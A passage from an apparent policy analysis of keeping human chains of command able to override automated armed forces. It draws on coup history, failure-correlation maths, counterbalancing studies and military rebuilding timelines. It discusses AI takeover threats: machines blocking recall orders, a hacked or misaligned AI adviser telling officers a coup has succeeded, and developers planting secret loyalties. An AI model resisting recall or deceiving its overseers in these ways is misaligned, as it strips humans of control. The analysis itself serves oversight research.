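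The coup in Gabon took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as Forethought states. About 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police seized the presidential palace at night and arrested President Léon M'ba without firing a shot. France then flew in more than 600 paratroopers, who defeated the rebels and restored M'ba within about two days. Ruth First, a South African writer on African coups, gives Gabon as an example of an outside power reinstating a government that its own forces had toppled.

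In Dahomey, Major Maurice Kouandété and 60 soldiers overthrew President Christophe Soglo in December 1967, but Kouandété had trouble establishing a government. France refused to recognise him, and after two days he handed the presidency to a more popular officer, though he remained powerful as prime minister.

The ten soldiers who started Ghana's coup of 31 December 1981 did not carry it out alone. Meredith and Duodu put the initial group at eight men, whom the army had dismissed for bad behaviour, in *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, a newspaper dispatch from January 1982. The men seized three armoured cars and drove around a large army camp calling for support, with little success. Several hours later, word spread that the popular former leader Jerry Rawlings was behind them. The garrison then joined in, and troops took the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station. President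 Hilla Limann had known the planned date for days but had made no special preparations.

In all three countries, the plotters initially had to overcome only the soldiers who were willing to resist, and there were hardly any of them. In Lanchester's terms, the opposing force was close to zero, regardless of the army's official size. A faction facing disobedient machines could repeat this only if most of the machines also did not resist.

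### Would machines hesitate?

Forethought gives several reasons why other soldiers stay out of a coup: fear of bloodshed, threats against key people, political pressure, real or apparent public support for the plotters, confusion that lasts until it is too late, and inertia. Most of these depend on human fears and relationships. A patrol robot has no family to lose in a civil war, and political pressure does not work on a software commander.

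Singh's theory of coups depends on soldiers being unable to tell who is winning, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out. Such uncertainty might still affect machines, but those that share sensor data could learn within seconds how many of them were still fighting, and a false radio announcement would not confuse them for long. A capable AI system might, however, avoid a fight it expected to lose. A faction could perhaps make it give way without a shot by convincing it that humans controlled the power stations, but the system may be better informed than the faction trying to deceive it.

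*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) suggests that bluffing may fail even against some human opponents. Seven of the eight cases that Singh studied in depth were in Ghana, which Orbach thinks led Singh to underestimate ideology. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, the conspirators assured other officers that the whole army had joined them. This stopped working once it became clear that Hitler was alive, because both sides believed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he lived. Machines pursuing a fixed goal may be more like those soldiers than like the garrison in Ghana, which changed sides after hearing the name of someone it liked.

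The humans could still be bluffed. Orbach recounts that in the Soviet coup of 1991 the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but called off their attack on the parliament after Yeltsin's side convinced them that officers were deserting in large numbers. Automated forces that ran communications for the ruler's 30,000 remaining humans could tell each unit that the others had surrendered. Humans would still make up 30% of the force, but perhaps few of them would fight.

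A faction could reduce this weakness by how it organises its people. De Bruin studied rulers who set up rival security forces to guard against their own armies. According to a summary by Hamilton College, she found that such forces make coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. Her evidence is about people resisting other people, but if it also applies to automated forces, 5,000 people in a separate guard whose careers depend on stopping a takeover would protect the faction better than 5,000 scattered among machine units.

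Machines could in one way be easier to keep out of a fight than soldiers. Forethought notes that a head of state might be able to use hacking or a flawed command structure to block military AI systems from intervening, even without gaining full control of them. A faction could prepare a similar block for an override. But if the block worked by sending the machines a command to stand down, it would only be another form of recall.

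### How far real forces have gone

Ukraine is one of the best sources of current evidence because its war with Russia has pushed both countries to use large numbers of drones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on competition and AI since updated with material from 2026, reviews official statements. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports drones that can complete a mission without a connection to their operator, and it wants faster decisions and less risk to its personnel. In March 2026 it opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI models, with the stated aim of making drones and other combat systems more autonomous.

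Ukraine's stated policy is still that humans make the final decisions. The paper separates autonomy in navigation and in the last stage of an attack from autonomy in choosing whom to attack. It reports that by the end of 2025 no weapon had appeared that could identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action. So machines had not yet taken over the choice of whom to attack, despite strong pressure to let them.

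A faction could keep a policy that humans make the final decisions, word for word, while greatly reducing the number of people who make them. If each of the ruler's 70,000 machines needs its own operator, 70,000 people could refuse to launch them, but if one operator can supervise 50 machines, only 1,400 could. The useful figure is the number of people per working machine, including those who launch, arm, repair and transport it.

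Humans can fill every enforcement role and still lose some control. An operator who flies a drone by radio can break off an attack at any moment, but an operator whose drone can finish its mission alone may be unable to call it back once the connection is lost. The second operator may be able to block only the launch, yet a headcount would treat the two the same.

Procurement and hiring records could help track these changes. Purchase orders can show how many machines a force has bought and who has the contract to repair them. Job advertisements and payrolls can show whether it is still hiring armourers, drone pilots and guards. A police department that buys 200 patrol robots and stops recruiting officers in the same year has probably decided to replace people. If it keeps recruiting at the old rate, the robots may be doing additional work.

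Purchase and payroll records also leave gaps. Governments often keep military budgets secret, and a machine listed in a purchase order may be sitting in a warehouse. Payrolls may include people who do not exist or never report for duty. They may also omit a manufacturer's employees who maintain the robots, although these workers hold some of the force's most important blocking roles. A software update can make a piloted drone autonomous without a new purchase or a dismissal, so a faction's dependence on machines could grow sharply while both sets of records stay the same.

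### Why no percentage is safe everywhere

The defeat route doesn't support a fixed rule such as "keep at least 30% of enforcement roles human". The share at which the two sides would be evenly matched depends heavily on how effective humans are relative to machines and on which combat law applies. If each human is five times as effective as a machine, the break-even share is 31% under the square law and 17% under the linear law. If each machine is five times as effective as a human, the shares are 69% and 83%. Nobody knows which of these figures is closest for a force that does not yet exist, and the answer would change with every new model of robot.

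The break-even share also leaves out the factors that decided the coups in Gabon and Ghana. A faction with a 10% share and an ally ready to send paratroopers may be safer than one with a 40% share and no allies. The break-even share also doesn't apply to the cut-off route, which depends more on where people work than on how many there are.

A very low share is therefore more informative than a high one. If 5,000 people face 95,000 machines, each person would have to be about eight times as effective as a machine under even the most favourable formula in the table, so the faction should assume that it cannot win by force and check whether it can still cut off supplies. A share of 60% is much weaker evidence that the faction could win, because those people may be unwilling to fight, too scattered to help each other, or dependent on a machine-run depot for ammunition.

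## When is a human chain of command independent of the automated one?

Human units may share many things with the machines besides an ammunition depot. To help with an override, a unit has to learn that something is wrong, receive an order it can trust, and then move and fight, all while the automated system is silent or feeding it false information. A guard of 5,000 people improves the faction's chances of cutting off or defeating its machines if it can do this, but it may never leave its barracks when needed if it gets its orders, maps and fuel through the machines' software.

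### What human units may share with the machines

No standard checklist exists for this kind of independence. Six dependencies probably matter in almost any force: communications, proof of who gave an order, military intelligence, advice, logistics and pay. Research on coups and military AI is somewhat useful on communications and advice, but much less so on the others.

A human guard that watches automated forces needs its own communications, because its members cannot act together if they cannot reach each other. A backup radio does not help if its signal passes through relays that the automated system manages. Rulers who feared their own armies have faced a similar problem. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) cites the political scientist James Quinlivan for the point that overlapping security agencies can watch an army because they have their own channels to the leader. The guard likewise needs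 radios or couriers on routes the machines do not run, and its independence also depends on who physically holds the masts and cables.

Software can imitate a voice convincingly, so guards who obey anyone who sounds like the ruler may stand down after a forged call. If they act only on orders confirmed through the network, whatever controls the network can block a real order by withholding the confirmation. Printed codes in sealed envelopes avoid both problems, but only for a short list of orders prepared in advance, such as "close the fuel depots".

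If drones and sensors supply all of a unit's intelligence on where everyone is and what they are doing, its officers may see nothing wrong on their map while machines surround the depots. Human scouts can check the map, but they should report what they see at the depots before looking at it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

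Forethought illustrates the danger of shared advice with a hypothetical coup. A military still has human troops but relies on AI for strategic advice. Several suppliers offer AI advisers, but most personnel use the same one because it is better than the others. Some senior officials, including the few with clearance for the most advanced hacking tools, break into that system. They use it to tell all military personnel at once that a coup has broad support in the military and is already settled. The plotters then take the key government buildings without serious opposition from the armed forces.

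The adviser plays the same role as the captured radio station in Singh's account of coups, and may be more effective. An officer who doubts a broadcast can ask a colleague, but here the colleague has just heard the same message from the same adviser. These officers command people with working rifles and full fuel tanks, and any headcount would include them all. A misaligned adviser could produce the same result without a hacker. The scenario is only an illustration, so it can't show how many officers would believe the message.

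A unit's supplies and vehicles limit how long it can act alone. In the earlier cut-off example, the machines ran for ten days on stored fuel after the crews stopped deliveries. People holding those depots would need at least ten days of food, water and ammunition, and vehicles that start without authorization from a central server. With only three days of supplies, they would probably have to give up the depots a week too early.

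Pay problems usually take longer to matter, since most soldiers would probably work through one missed payday in an emergency. But payroll software could cause trouble within hours if it also holds the personnel records used to control access to doors and armouries, or if whoever controls it promises a bonus to everyone who stays at home. A printed roster and some cash in a safe would be enough to pay soldiers for a few weeks.

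A unit that needs all six can fail if any one of them does. If each holds up 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold up together 53% of the time (0.9⁶). For all six to hold up together at least 90% of the time, each would have to hold up more than 98% of the time.

### The cost of a shared cause

Suppose that in 10% of crises the automated chain of command no longer carries the faction's orders to the machines, and that in 10% of crises the people in the human chain cannot act. If these failures are independent, both happen in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of crises.

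Now suppose that 30% of each chain's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a satellite outage or a faulty update to software they share. Reliability engineers call this fraction the *beta factor*, β. If each chain fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the result is 0.03 + 0.07², or about 3.5%, of which 3 percentage points come from shared causes.

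For an override, the more useful figure is the chance that the human chain fails when the automated one has already failed. This is the chance that both fail divided by the chance that the automated one fails, which is 0.1 here.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both chains fail | Human chain fails when the automated one has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
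| 30% | 3.5% | 35% |
| 60% | 6.2% | 62% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

In every row, the human chain fails in 10% of crises overall, so a faction that tested only the human chain would get the same reassuring result whether its people were a real backup or no backup.

The two chains can fail together even if they share no equipment. Ghanem uses a more general formula, which goes back to Eckhardt and Lee's work on backup software. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus their covariance, which is positive if the situations that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Suppose one crisis in ten involves a national blackout, in which each chain fails 55% of the time, and that each fails 5% of the time in other crises. Each chain then fails 10% of the time on average. Even if the two are otherwise independent, both fail in 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about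 3.3%, of crises.

These calculations cover only accidental failures. If hostile machines control a shared component that the human chain needs, they can disable the chain at any time, however rarely that component fails in normal use. Against a force that is resisting, the 35% is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate.

### Estimating the shared fraction

An engineer could begin by listing, for each chain, everything that has to work between the first report of trouble and the arrival of troops, including radios, relays, satellites, clocks, maps, login servers, power supplies and outside contractors. Anything on both lists is a possible common cause of failure. Maintenance records can then show how often one fault disables both chains. If the human chain failed 20 times in the past five years, and in 6 of those cases the same fault also disabled the automated chain, the shared fraction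 is about 30%.

Tracing works best for equipment people know about. It may miss the same software buried inside two products, or a contractor who quietly uses the same subcontractor as a rival. Six failures out of 20 is also a small sample, and most of them will have been minor faults on ordinary days.

Exercises can find what the lists leave out, but ordinary ones are inefficient because a clean record is very weak evidence that the chains are independent. Over 20 drills with both chains operating normally, a faction has an 82% chance of seeing no double failure if the chains are independent, and still a 49% chance if 30% of their failures are shared.

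A faction can test whether its human chain of command is independent by deliberately making the automated chain fail and checking whether the human chain still works. If the human chain fails 10% of the time on its own, it should fail in about two of 20 such exercises if it is independent, and in about seven if 30% of the automated chain's failures have causes that also disable the human chain. But the organisers have to reproduce realistic causes, such as a regional blackout or a bad software update. Simply switching off the automated system would show whether the human chain needs that system, but not whether a storm would disable both.

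In some exercises, the automated system should also keep running and send false maps and forged orders. A unit that copes well when the system goes silent, because it knows something is wrong, may still follow a plausible false order.

### Counting rival forces

Political scientists have measured a related kind of independence for decades. Rulers often divide their armed men among an army, a presidential guard, a militarised police force and perhaps a militia, so that no single commander can overthrow them. The usual name for this is *counterbalancing*. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt measured it by adapting a formula that other researchers had used to count political parties. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of personnel in each organisation able to fight on the ground, then

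effective number of forces = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The effective number of forces is 1 for a single army and 2 for two forces of equal size. If an army has 50% of the personnel, a police force 30% and a guard 20%, the squares of the shares add up to 0.38. The effective number is 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which is below 3 because the forces are unequal in size.

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found a U-shaped pattern in data from 1975 to 1999. The risk of a coup attempt was lowest in countries with about two equally strong forces and higher in those with fewer or more. Whether the attempts succeeded showed no such pattern. Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago, in *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, found a turning point at about the same place in 4,408 country-years from 1971 to 2007, of which 170 included at least one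 coup attempt. The second study's figures for navies and armies come from the *Military Balance* yearbook, whose inconsistencies and possible coding errors mainly concern paramilitary forces, which are often the forces that a ruler sets up against the army.

Erica De Bruin, who studies rival security forces, told Hamilton College in an interview that it is crucial for counterbalancing forces to report to the regime independently of the military chain of command. Her dataset covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records how each was commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed (De Bruin, 2021). She built it from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin, 2021, in *6+1 Questions*).

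*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combines statistics with case studies of sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. It finds that rival forces help to defeat coups mainly because some soldiers resist. The cases give less support to the idea that rival forces stop coups by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. Soldiers in a rival force have a reason to resist because a new ruler may disband or demote their unit, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

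Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts. The risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new rival force. De Bruin thinks this is because the regular military resents the newcomer, but she could not rule out that rulers create such forces when a coup is already likely. The risk rose after the creation of militias and intelligence services, but did not change significantly after the creation of presidential guards or militarised police.

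Researchers disagree on whether counterbalancing deters coups. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) found that it does, using data from 1961 to 2000. Jin reports that Powell's result depended on how counterbalancing was measured: the effective number of forces had no significant relationship with coup attempts or their success, but having paramilitary forces reduced both. Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, was unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and wanted the old and new measures compared on the same outcomes.

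A human guard force would probably be as willing to resist a takeover by machines as one by a general, but it might learn of the machines' takeover too late to resist. Human plotters usually announce that they have won because they need others to accept it. Machines that don't need anyone's acceptance could take over without announcing it.

Separate forces also have drawbacks. According to The Strategy Bridge, an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. That risk would make an override more dangerous. The guard could also stage its own coup. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) found in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that countries that did more than their opponents to guard against coups fought worse. They argue that such measures harm soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate units. Human units kept apart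 for safety may therefore be worse at fighting together against the machines.

### Three forces on one network

Suppose the army, police and guard in the earlier example all receive their orders, maps and targets through one battle network. A single fault or intruder could then stop all three. The effective number of forces would still be 2.6, and a researcher reading the organisation charts would still record three separate forces, because their commanders report to different ministers. The effective number would also stay the same if the ruler replaced every soldier in the army with a robot, as long as the totals did not change.

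A simple adaptation would be to calculate the effective number separately for each dependency, grouping together units that share it. If the army and police use one battle network and the guard has its own radios, the shares are 80% and 20%, and the effective number for communications is about 1.5. If all three use the same AI adviser, the effective number for advice is 1. The dependency with the lowest number needs attention first. Nobody has tested this version against real events, and it keeps the original formula's assumption that personnel numbers reflect strength.

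For a faction with automated forces, the calculation should also show which groups are human. An automated army and an automated police force on separate networks would have an effective number of up to 2 for communications, but no human chain of command.

De Bruin's data end in 2010, so they reveal little about how a common battle network would change her results. The rival forces in her study could have their own barracks, weapons and officers. A later example is Gabon in 2019, where, according to Jin, troops and gendarmes who normally answer to the interior minister were crucial in defeating a coup attempt by an army lieutenant. If those gendarmes had depended on the army's network for every order, answering to a separate minister might not have helped them much.

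### Can several AI suppliers replace human independence?

A faction may hope to avoid this problem by buying its AI from several companies. If one company's machines or advisers go wrong, the other companies' systems could raise the alarm or take over. Forethought recommends that governments develop military AI with systems from several independent projects, to reduce the risk that one developer has built in a secret loyalty.

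Systems from different suppliers can still fail in the same way. Ghanem studies software projects in which one AI model writes the code, another defends it and a third attacks it to find weaknesses. Ghanem lists what such models may share, including training data, a base model, the developer's training methods, and the tools and prompts around the model. Changing the supplier removes the shared training methods and perhaps the base model, but two companies may still have trained on much the same public data.

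The evidence that Ghanem collects suggests that programs written separately can still fail together. In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. An analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models found security flaws in at least 62% of them, and every model made broadly the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. Nobody has yet measured whether models that build, defend and test the same system fail together across all three jobs, and none of this evidence comes from armed forces.

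Ghanem proposes a measure that a military could adapt, the *coincident-failure ratio*. It divides the observed rate at which two systems fail together by the rate expected if they were independent, so a ratio of 1 means independence. In the earlier example, where both chains fail in 3.5% of crises instead of the expected 1%, the ratio is 3.5. To test two AI advisers, an outside team could plant errors in a battle plan and measure the share that the second adviser misses, then compare it with the share it misses of the first adviser's own errors. If the second adviser misses 10% of the planted errors but 30% of the first adviser's, the ratio is 3, and the second adviser is a poor check on the first.

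Adding suppliers does little to prevent failures that affect all of them. If each supplier's system fails 10% of the time and 30% of those failures are common to every system, two suppliers fail together about 3.5% of the time, and three or even ten about 3.0%. Cutting the shared fraction to 10% would help much more, lowering the rate for two suppliers to 1.8%.

Sharing can also occur further up the supply chain. Forethought points out that many defence contractors might have to use the leading AI project's systems to stay competitive. Those systems could then pass on a secret loyalty, or the same security holes, to products from different manufacturers, even though a procurement record would show several suppliers.

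Another proposal is to make each model easy to replace. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) was prompted by a dispute in early 2026 in which the Pentagon treated the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after disagreements over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Wei and Shu worry that a supplier can shape military decisions by restricting uses, changing the model or threatening to withdraw it. They propose putting commercial models behind a state-owned software layer that assigns each task to a model, logs what happens and requires human approval for serious actions. They suggest testing whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

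A military could test how much leverage a supplier has by removing that supplier's model for a week and seeing what stops working. Wei and Shu's paper is conceptual and reports no such trial. They also want plans for working in a reduced mode when a model is unavailable, and one such plan could be to rely on a human chain of command with its own radios and maps.

But humans may not be able to override a model just because it is replaceable. Every model and every human request would pass through the state-owned layer, making it a new common dependency. If a hostile model gained control of that layer, having three approved substitutes would not help. And if officers replace a model by sending a command through software it can influence, the model might be able to block the command, just as it might block a recall order.

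Having several AI suppliers helps most with detecting mistakes. A second AI adviser with different training data might spot a false map produced by the first, and could do so faster than a group of officers. Simpler tools may be even more independent than a second adviser. Ghanem argues that conventional software checks and mathematical proofs do not share a language model's blind spots, at least for the faults they are designed to catch. A guard could similarly use a printed code or a mechanical fuel gauge, because neither depends on anything the adviser has learned.

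Humans also have shared weaknesses, as the 27 human-written programs show. Officers from the same academy may trust the same false report. But a software update cannot change all their minds overnight, and they can inspect a depot in person. Ghanem accepts that machines can supply much of the independence a system needs, but would give people last-resort authority to halt it because every automated check inside it may be compromised. That authority is of little use to a faction whose people learn about the emergency from the system they are supposed to halt.

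## How long would it take to rebuild a human force?

A faction with too few people to stop its machines might plan to recruit more if trouble came. *Reconstitution time* is how long it would need to field a human force able to do the essential enforcement work. Assembling a few thousand guards could take a month or two, provided the faction has kept in touch with its former soldiers. Building an army with its own sergeants and officers would probably take years.

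### The longest path

A faction can buy rifles and radios while its recruits are still learning to march, so the total depends on the slowest of these tasks and not on their sum:

reconstitution time = time to decide + longest of (recruits, leaders, equipment) + unit training

Here "recruits" means the time needed to find and train ordinary soldiers or police, "leaders" the time to find or develop sergeants and officers, and "equipment" the time to obtain weapons, radios and vehicles that people can use without the automated system. Unit training comes last because it requires all three.

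The Selective Service System's *Return to the Draft* describes how the United States would resume conscription. Congress would first have to change the law. The agency would then recall its staff, draw birthdays in a televised lottery and order people to report for medical and other checks. It must deliver the first recruits within 193 days of the start of the crisis and the change in the law. No real draft has tested this requirement, because the country last drafted anyone in 1973.

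A draft also needs an up-to-date list of names. US law calls for men under 26 to be registered automatically from December 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026). But the Selective Service System withdrew its proposed rules for this in July, as Hasbrouck reported in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* (2026).

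Infantry recruits train for 18 weeks, according to the U.S. Army's *197th Infantry Brigade Ceremony Information*. The length is partly a matter of choice, since the Army had raised it from 14 weeks to 22 in 2019 (Brading, 2019, *22-week infantry OSUT set to increase lethality*).

Police training takes about as long. The basic course averages 806 hours, or 20 weeks at 40 hours a week (Buehler 2025, *State and Local Law Enforcement Training Academies’ Training Topics and Instructors, 2022*). About 89% of academies also require field training, which averages another 503 hours where the academy oversees it. A faction that only wanted guards could skip much of this. The average course includes 73 hours on firearms, and courses that cover protests and public order spend about 8 hours on them.

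Recruits who have finished a course still need to train together before they can fight as a unit. *Expandability of the 21st Century Army* (Dewar, Bankes and colleagues, 2000), a RAND study of how the US Army might grow in an emergency, allows 102 days for this training in a heavy brigade, which has several thousand soldiers with tanks and other armoured vehicles. They train first in squads, then in companies, and finally as a whole brigade. Recruits who join an existing unit can skip most of this. In 1993, 175 new infantrymen joined a division in Somalia and were in the battle of Mogadishu three weeks after finishing their basic course.

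Leaders take the longest to develop. Dewar and colleagues describe a 24- to 26-week course that turns civilians into infantry lieutenants, but they say a squad leader, usually a staff sergeant in charge of about nine soldiers, needs several years of experience. During the Vietnam War, the Army made "shake and bake" sergeants out of promising recruits, though at a rank below staff sergeant. A battalion commander, who leads several hundred soldiers, has usually served for more than fifteen years.

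If leaders and equipment are ready, the first brigade of draftees would take 193 + 126 + 102 = 421 days, or about 14 months. If they are not, a better guide is the 2016 estimate by Major General William Hix, then the US Army's director of strategy, that building a good brigade from scratch can take two or three years (Lopez, 2016, *Army to evaluate advise, assist brigades as tools of rapid force expansion*). Even that estimate assumes the new brigade can draw its officers from a large existing army.

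### A few guards or a whole army

How long rebuilding takes depends on what the faction needs the force to do. Suppose it wants to hold 50 key sites, such as fuel depots and power stations, with 12 people on duty at each at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the work of 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so the faction would need about 2,500 guards. Replacing 95,000 machines that also work around the clock would take about 400,000 people, even if each person did as much in an hour as a machine.

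| Goal | Main steps | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Former soldiers guard key sites | Recall, then a four-week refresher course | 1 month, plus the time to find them |
| Volunteers guard key sites | 18 weeks of infantry training | 4 months, plus recruiting |
| First brigade of draftees, with leaders and equipment available | Draft, infantry course, unit training | 14 months |
| A capable brigade built from scratch | All of these, plus developing leaders | 2 to 3 years |

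A large expansion would take longer still. In *Assessing the Army's Ability to Regenerate Its Active Component End Strength*, Nataraj, Markel and colleagues (2017) modelled what it would take to restore the US Army's wartime supply of deployable troops from an active force of 450,000 or 420,000. They concluded that the Army could do it in five years, but that this growth would exceed recent experience and in most conditions require accepting more low-quality recruits. The estimate assumes a country that still has hundreds of thousands of serving soldiers.

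The time needed to equip a human force depends on what equipment it needs. Dewar and colleagues found that tanks and other heavy weapons are usually the slowest part of an expansion. For light infantry, the only possible industrial shortage they found was trucks, and they did not think this would slow the Army's expansion because commercial factories make similar ones. That might not be true in an automated country, where new trucks may be built without steering wheels.

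### Growth from a small core

A simple model shows why it matters how many trained people a faction keeps. Suppose the ruler has 2,000. Half of them teach, and each instructor takes ten recruits through a six-month course. After six months the force has 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,000 people. If half of those then teach, they add 60,000 more, and the force reaches 72,000 after a year. It grows sixfold with each course:

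people after k courses = 2,000 × 6ᵏ

If a trained force can grow sixfold every six months, a ruler who starts with 200 people has 1,200 after six months and 7,200 after a year. At that rate, losing nine-tenths of the original 200 delays rebuilding by less than eight months. A ruler who starts with nobody has no one to train recruits, and would have to find instructors among retired soldiers or in an ally's army. AI tutors could do the training instead, but they would be the kind of system the recruits might have to stop.

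The model underestimates the rebuilding time, mainly because it assumes people can teach as soon as they graduate. According to the news site Police1, 70% of US police academies require full-time instructors to have worked in law enforcement, for four years on average. If graduates can't teach during the first two years, growth is linear and the size of the core matters far more.

| Trained people at the start | After 1 year, if graduates teach at once | After 2 years, if graduates teach at once | After 2 years, if only the original core teaches |
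|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 72,000 | 2,592,000 | 42,000 |
| 200 | 7,200 | 259,200 | 4,200 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the force of 72,000 would have too few experienced leaders. With one leader for every nine soldiers, it would need 8,000 squad leaders, but only 2,000 of its members would have served for more than a year, and half of those would be busy teaching.

The original 2,000 also can't train anyone while the ruler needs them to guard the fuel depots. Dewar and colleagues found the same conflict in their model, where the number of advanced training centres was the biggest factor in how fast the Army could grow. They estimated that the Army could staff about three centres for heavy brigades without drawing on its combat units. Each additional centre would take about one and a half active brigades to serve as instructors and as the mock enemy.

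### How fast armies have grown

Real armies have grown more slowly than the force in the model, even with strong industrial support. The Army historian Schubert gives figures for the United States in the Second World War. In late 1939 President Roosevelt authorised 227,000 soldiers for the Regular Army and 235,000 for the part-time National Guard. The Army reached 1.5 million in the middle of 1941 and 5.4 million at the end of 1942. Over those last eighteen months it doubled about every ten months, whereas the force in the model doubles in a little over two.

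Housing and equipment, as well as instructors, limited how fast the Army could grow. The War Department had to slow enlistment because it had not built enough barracks, and in June 1941 most of the equipment that the 1.5 million soldiers needed did not yet exist. The United States had also entered the First World War with no stockpiles, in April 1917. It passed a draft law the next month and had more than 3.5 million soldiers by the end of the war. Schubert writes that producing equipment, supplies and facilities was a far greater challenge than finding the men.

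The expansion of 1942 is the best documented example of growth from a *cadre*, a small group of experienced people around whom a new unit forms. *The Building and Training of Infantry Divisions* (Wiley, 1946) describes the standard plan. An existing division gave up 172 officers and 1,190 enlisted men. Another 452 officers, most of them fresh from officer schools, joined them shortly before the new division formed, followed by about 13,400 recruits. Each member of the cadre had about ten newcomers to absorb, the same ratio as in the growth model, but the training took 44 weeks instead of 26. At that pace, the ruler's 2,000 people would need about 20 months to become 72,000.

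The cadre gave the new division a working chain of command before the recruits arrived. The parent division's commander chose the cadre's enlisted members two to three months ahead, promoted them to their new positions and had them trained for the work. The new division's commander and senior staff spent a month at a staff college. Many of the instructors were still learning, and the plan included evening classes for them to prepare the next day's lessons. The Army formed 38 divisions this way in 1942 alone.

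The Army's older divisions repeatedly lost experienced men and received untrained replacements, so for a time the Army got worse as it grew. A faction that has to fight while it expands could not easily accept that decline.

In 2016, Hix described a modern version of the same idea, in which the Army would keep brigades made up mostly of officers and sergeants, who would advise foreign armies in peacetime and take in recruits in an emergency. Iraq is a well-known case of rebuilding without such a core. The American-led occupation dissolved the Iraqi army in 2003, and the new army took years to become effective.

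### Skills that fade

If a ruler dismisses 10,000 soldiers and counts them as a reserve, that reserve shrinks over time. If 15% of those remaining become too old, too ill or too hard to find each year, about 4,400 are left after five years and 2,000 after ten. Those who come back will have forgotten some of their training.

Training schedules give an indirect idea of how long rebuilding would take. Dewar and colleagues report that refresher courses last about four weeks for members of the Individual Ready Reserve, former active-duty soldiers whom the Army can recall. Whole units take much longer. The Army estimated that a National Guard division would need 9 to 12 months to prepare for war, even though its members were still serving part-time. Some of that time was for filling vacancies, so forgotten skills don't explain the whole difference. Still, it suggests that soldiers relearn individual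 skills, such as using a rifle, faster than a headquarters relearns how to direct several thousand people.

Even full-time units need regular practice. In the 1990s, active heavy brigades returned to the National Training Center in California about every two years. When the RAND model required trained brigades to go back for retraining, they took up all the places, and the Army could produce no new brigades unless it opened more centres. A faction that rebuilds slowly could have the same problem, with its instructors fully occupied retraining the people they trained first.

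None of these schedules measures what happens to soldiers who work beside capable machines. They may never have learned to read a paper map or plan a patrol, so they would have no such skills to refresh. The payroll would list them as trained, but the growth model should not count them as instructors until someone has checked what they can do without the machines.

The faction can test its reserve directly by recalling a random sample. If it writes to 500 former soldiers, 300 report for duty and 210 of those pass a refresher course, then 42% of the sample is usable, and a list of 10,000 would yield about 4,200 guards. This estimate would probably be too high for a real crisis, when some people will stay at home to protect their families or refuse to serve that ruler.

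Official plans may also be optimistic because a timetable that nobody has used for decades can contain errors that nobody has had a reason to find. *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning* argues that the US Army no longer keeps mobilization at the centre of its planning, a lesson it should have learned from the years before the Second World War.

### When rebuilding would come too late

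In the earlier example, the ruler with 5,000 people had an override window of 20 days. The first brigade of draftees would arrive about 400 days after that window closed. Even former soldiers who needed only a four-week refresher course would arrive eight days too late. If a faction suddenly has to override its machines, it has only the people already trained and in place.

Dewar and colleagues state the general condition for an army that has to be ready for a growing enemy. In simplified form,

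force ready now + force it can add within a given time > threat at the end of that time

This condition has to hold over every length of time, including a single day, when the army can add almost nothing. The paper calls this a gross simplification, but it shows that the threat can grow too, which the reconstitution time alone leaves out. If 95,000 machines can build more of themselves and increase by 5% a month, there will be about 188,000 by the time the first draftee brigade is ready.

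The indicator is much more useful when the danger develops slowly. Suppose the ruler learns that in three years automated workshops will be able to repair the machines without human mechanics. If rebuilding a human force would take 14 months, the ruler has 22 months to decide whether to do it. If it would now take four years, the rebuilding should have started a year ago.

The time it takes to rebuild a human force may matter most after a ruler has successfully cut off the automated forces, which could leave only 200 people to police a country. If 4,000 former soldiers could be on the streets within six weeks, the ruler might order the cut-off sooner. The new force would take no part in the override itself, but it would reduce the harm from losing the automated forces.

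The ability to rebuild quickly could also deter a takeover. An AI system or a disloyal general who expects the faction to field a new human force within weeks has less to gain from seizing control than one who expects it to take years. But deterrence works only against opponents who plan ahead, so it doesn't prevent malfunctions, and it fails if the opponent could prevent the rebuilding.

### Rebuilding against opposition

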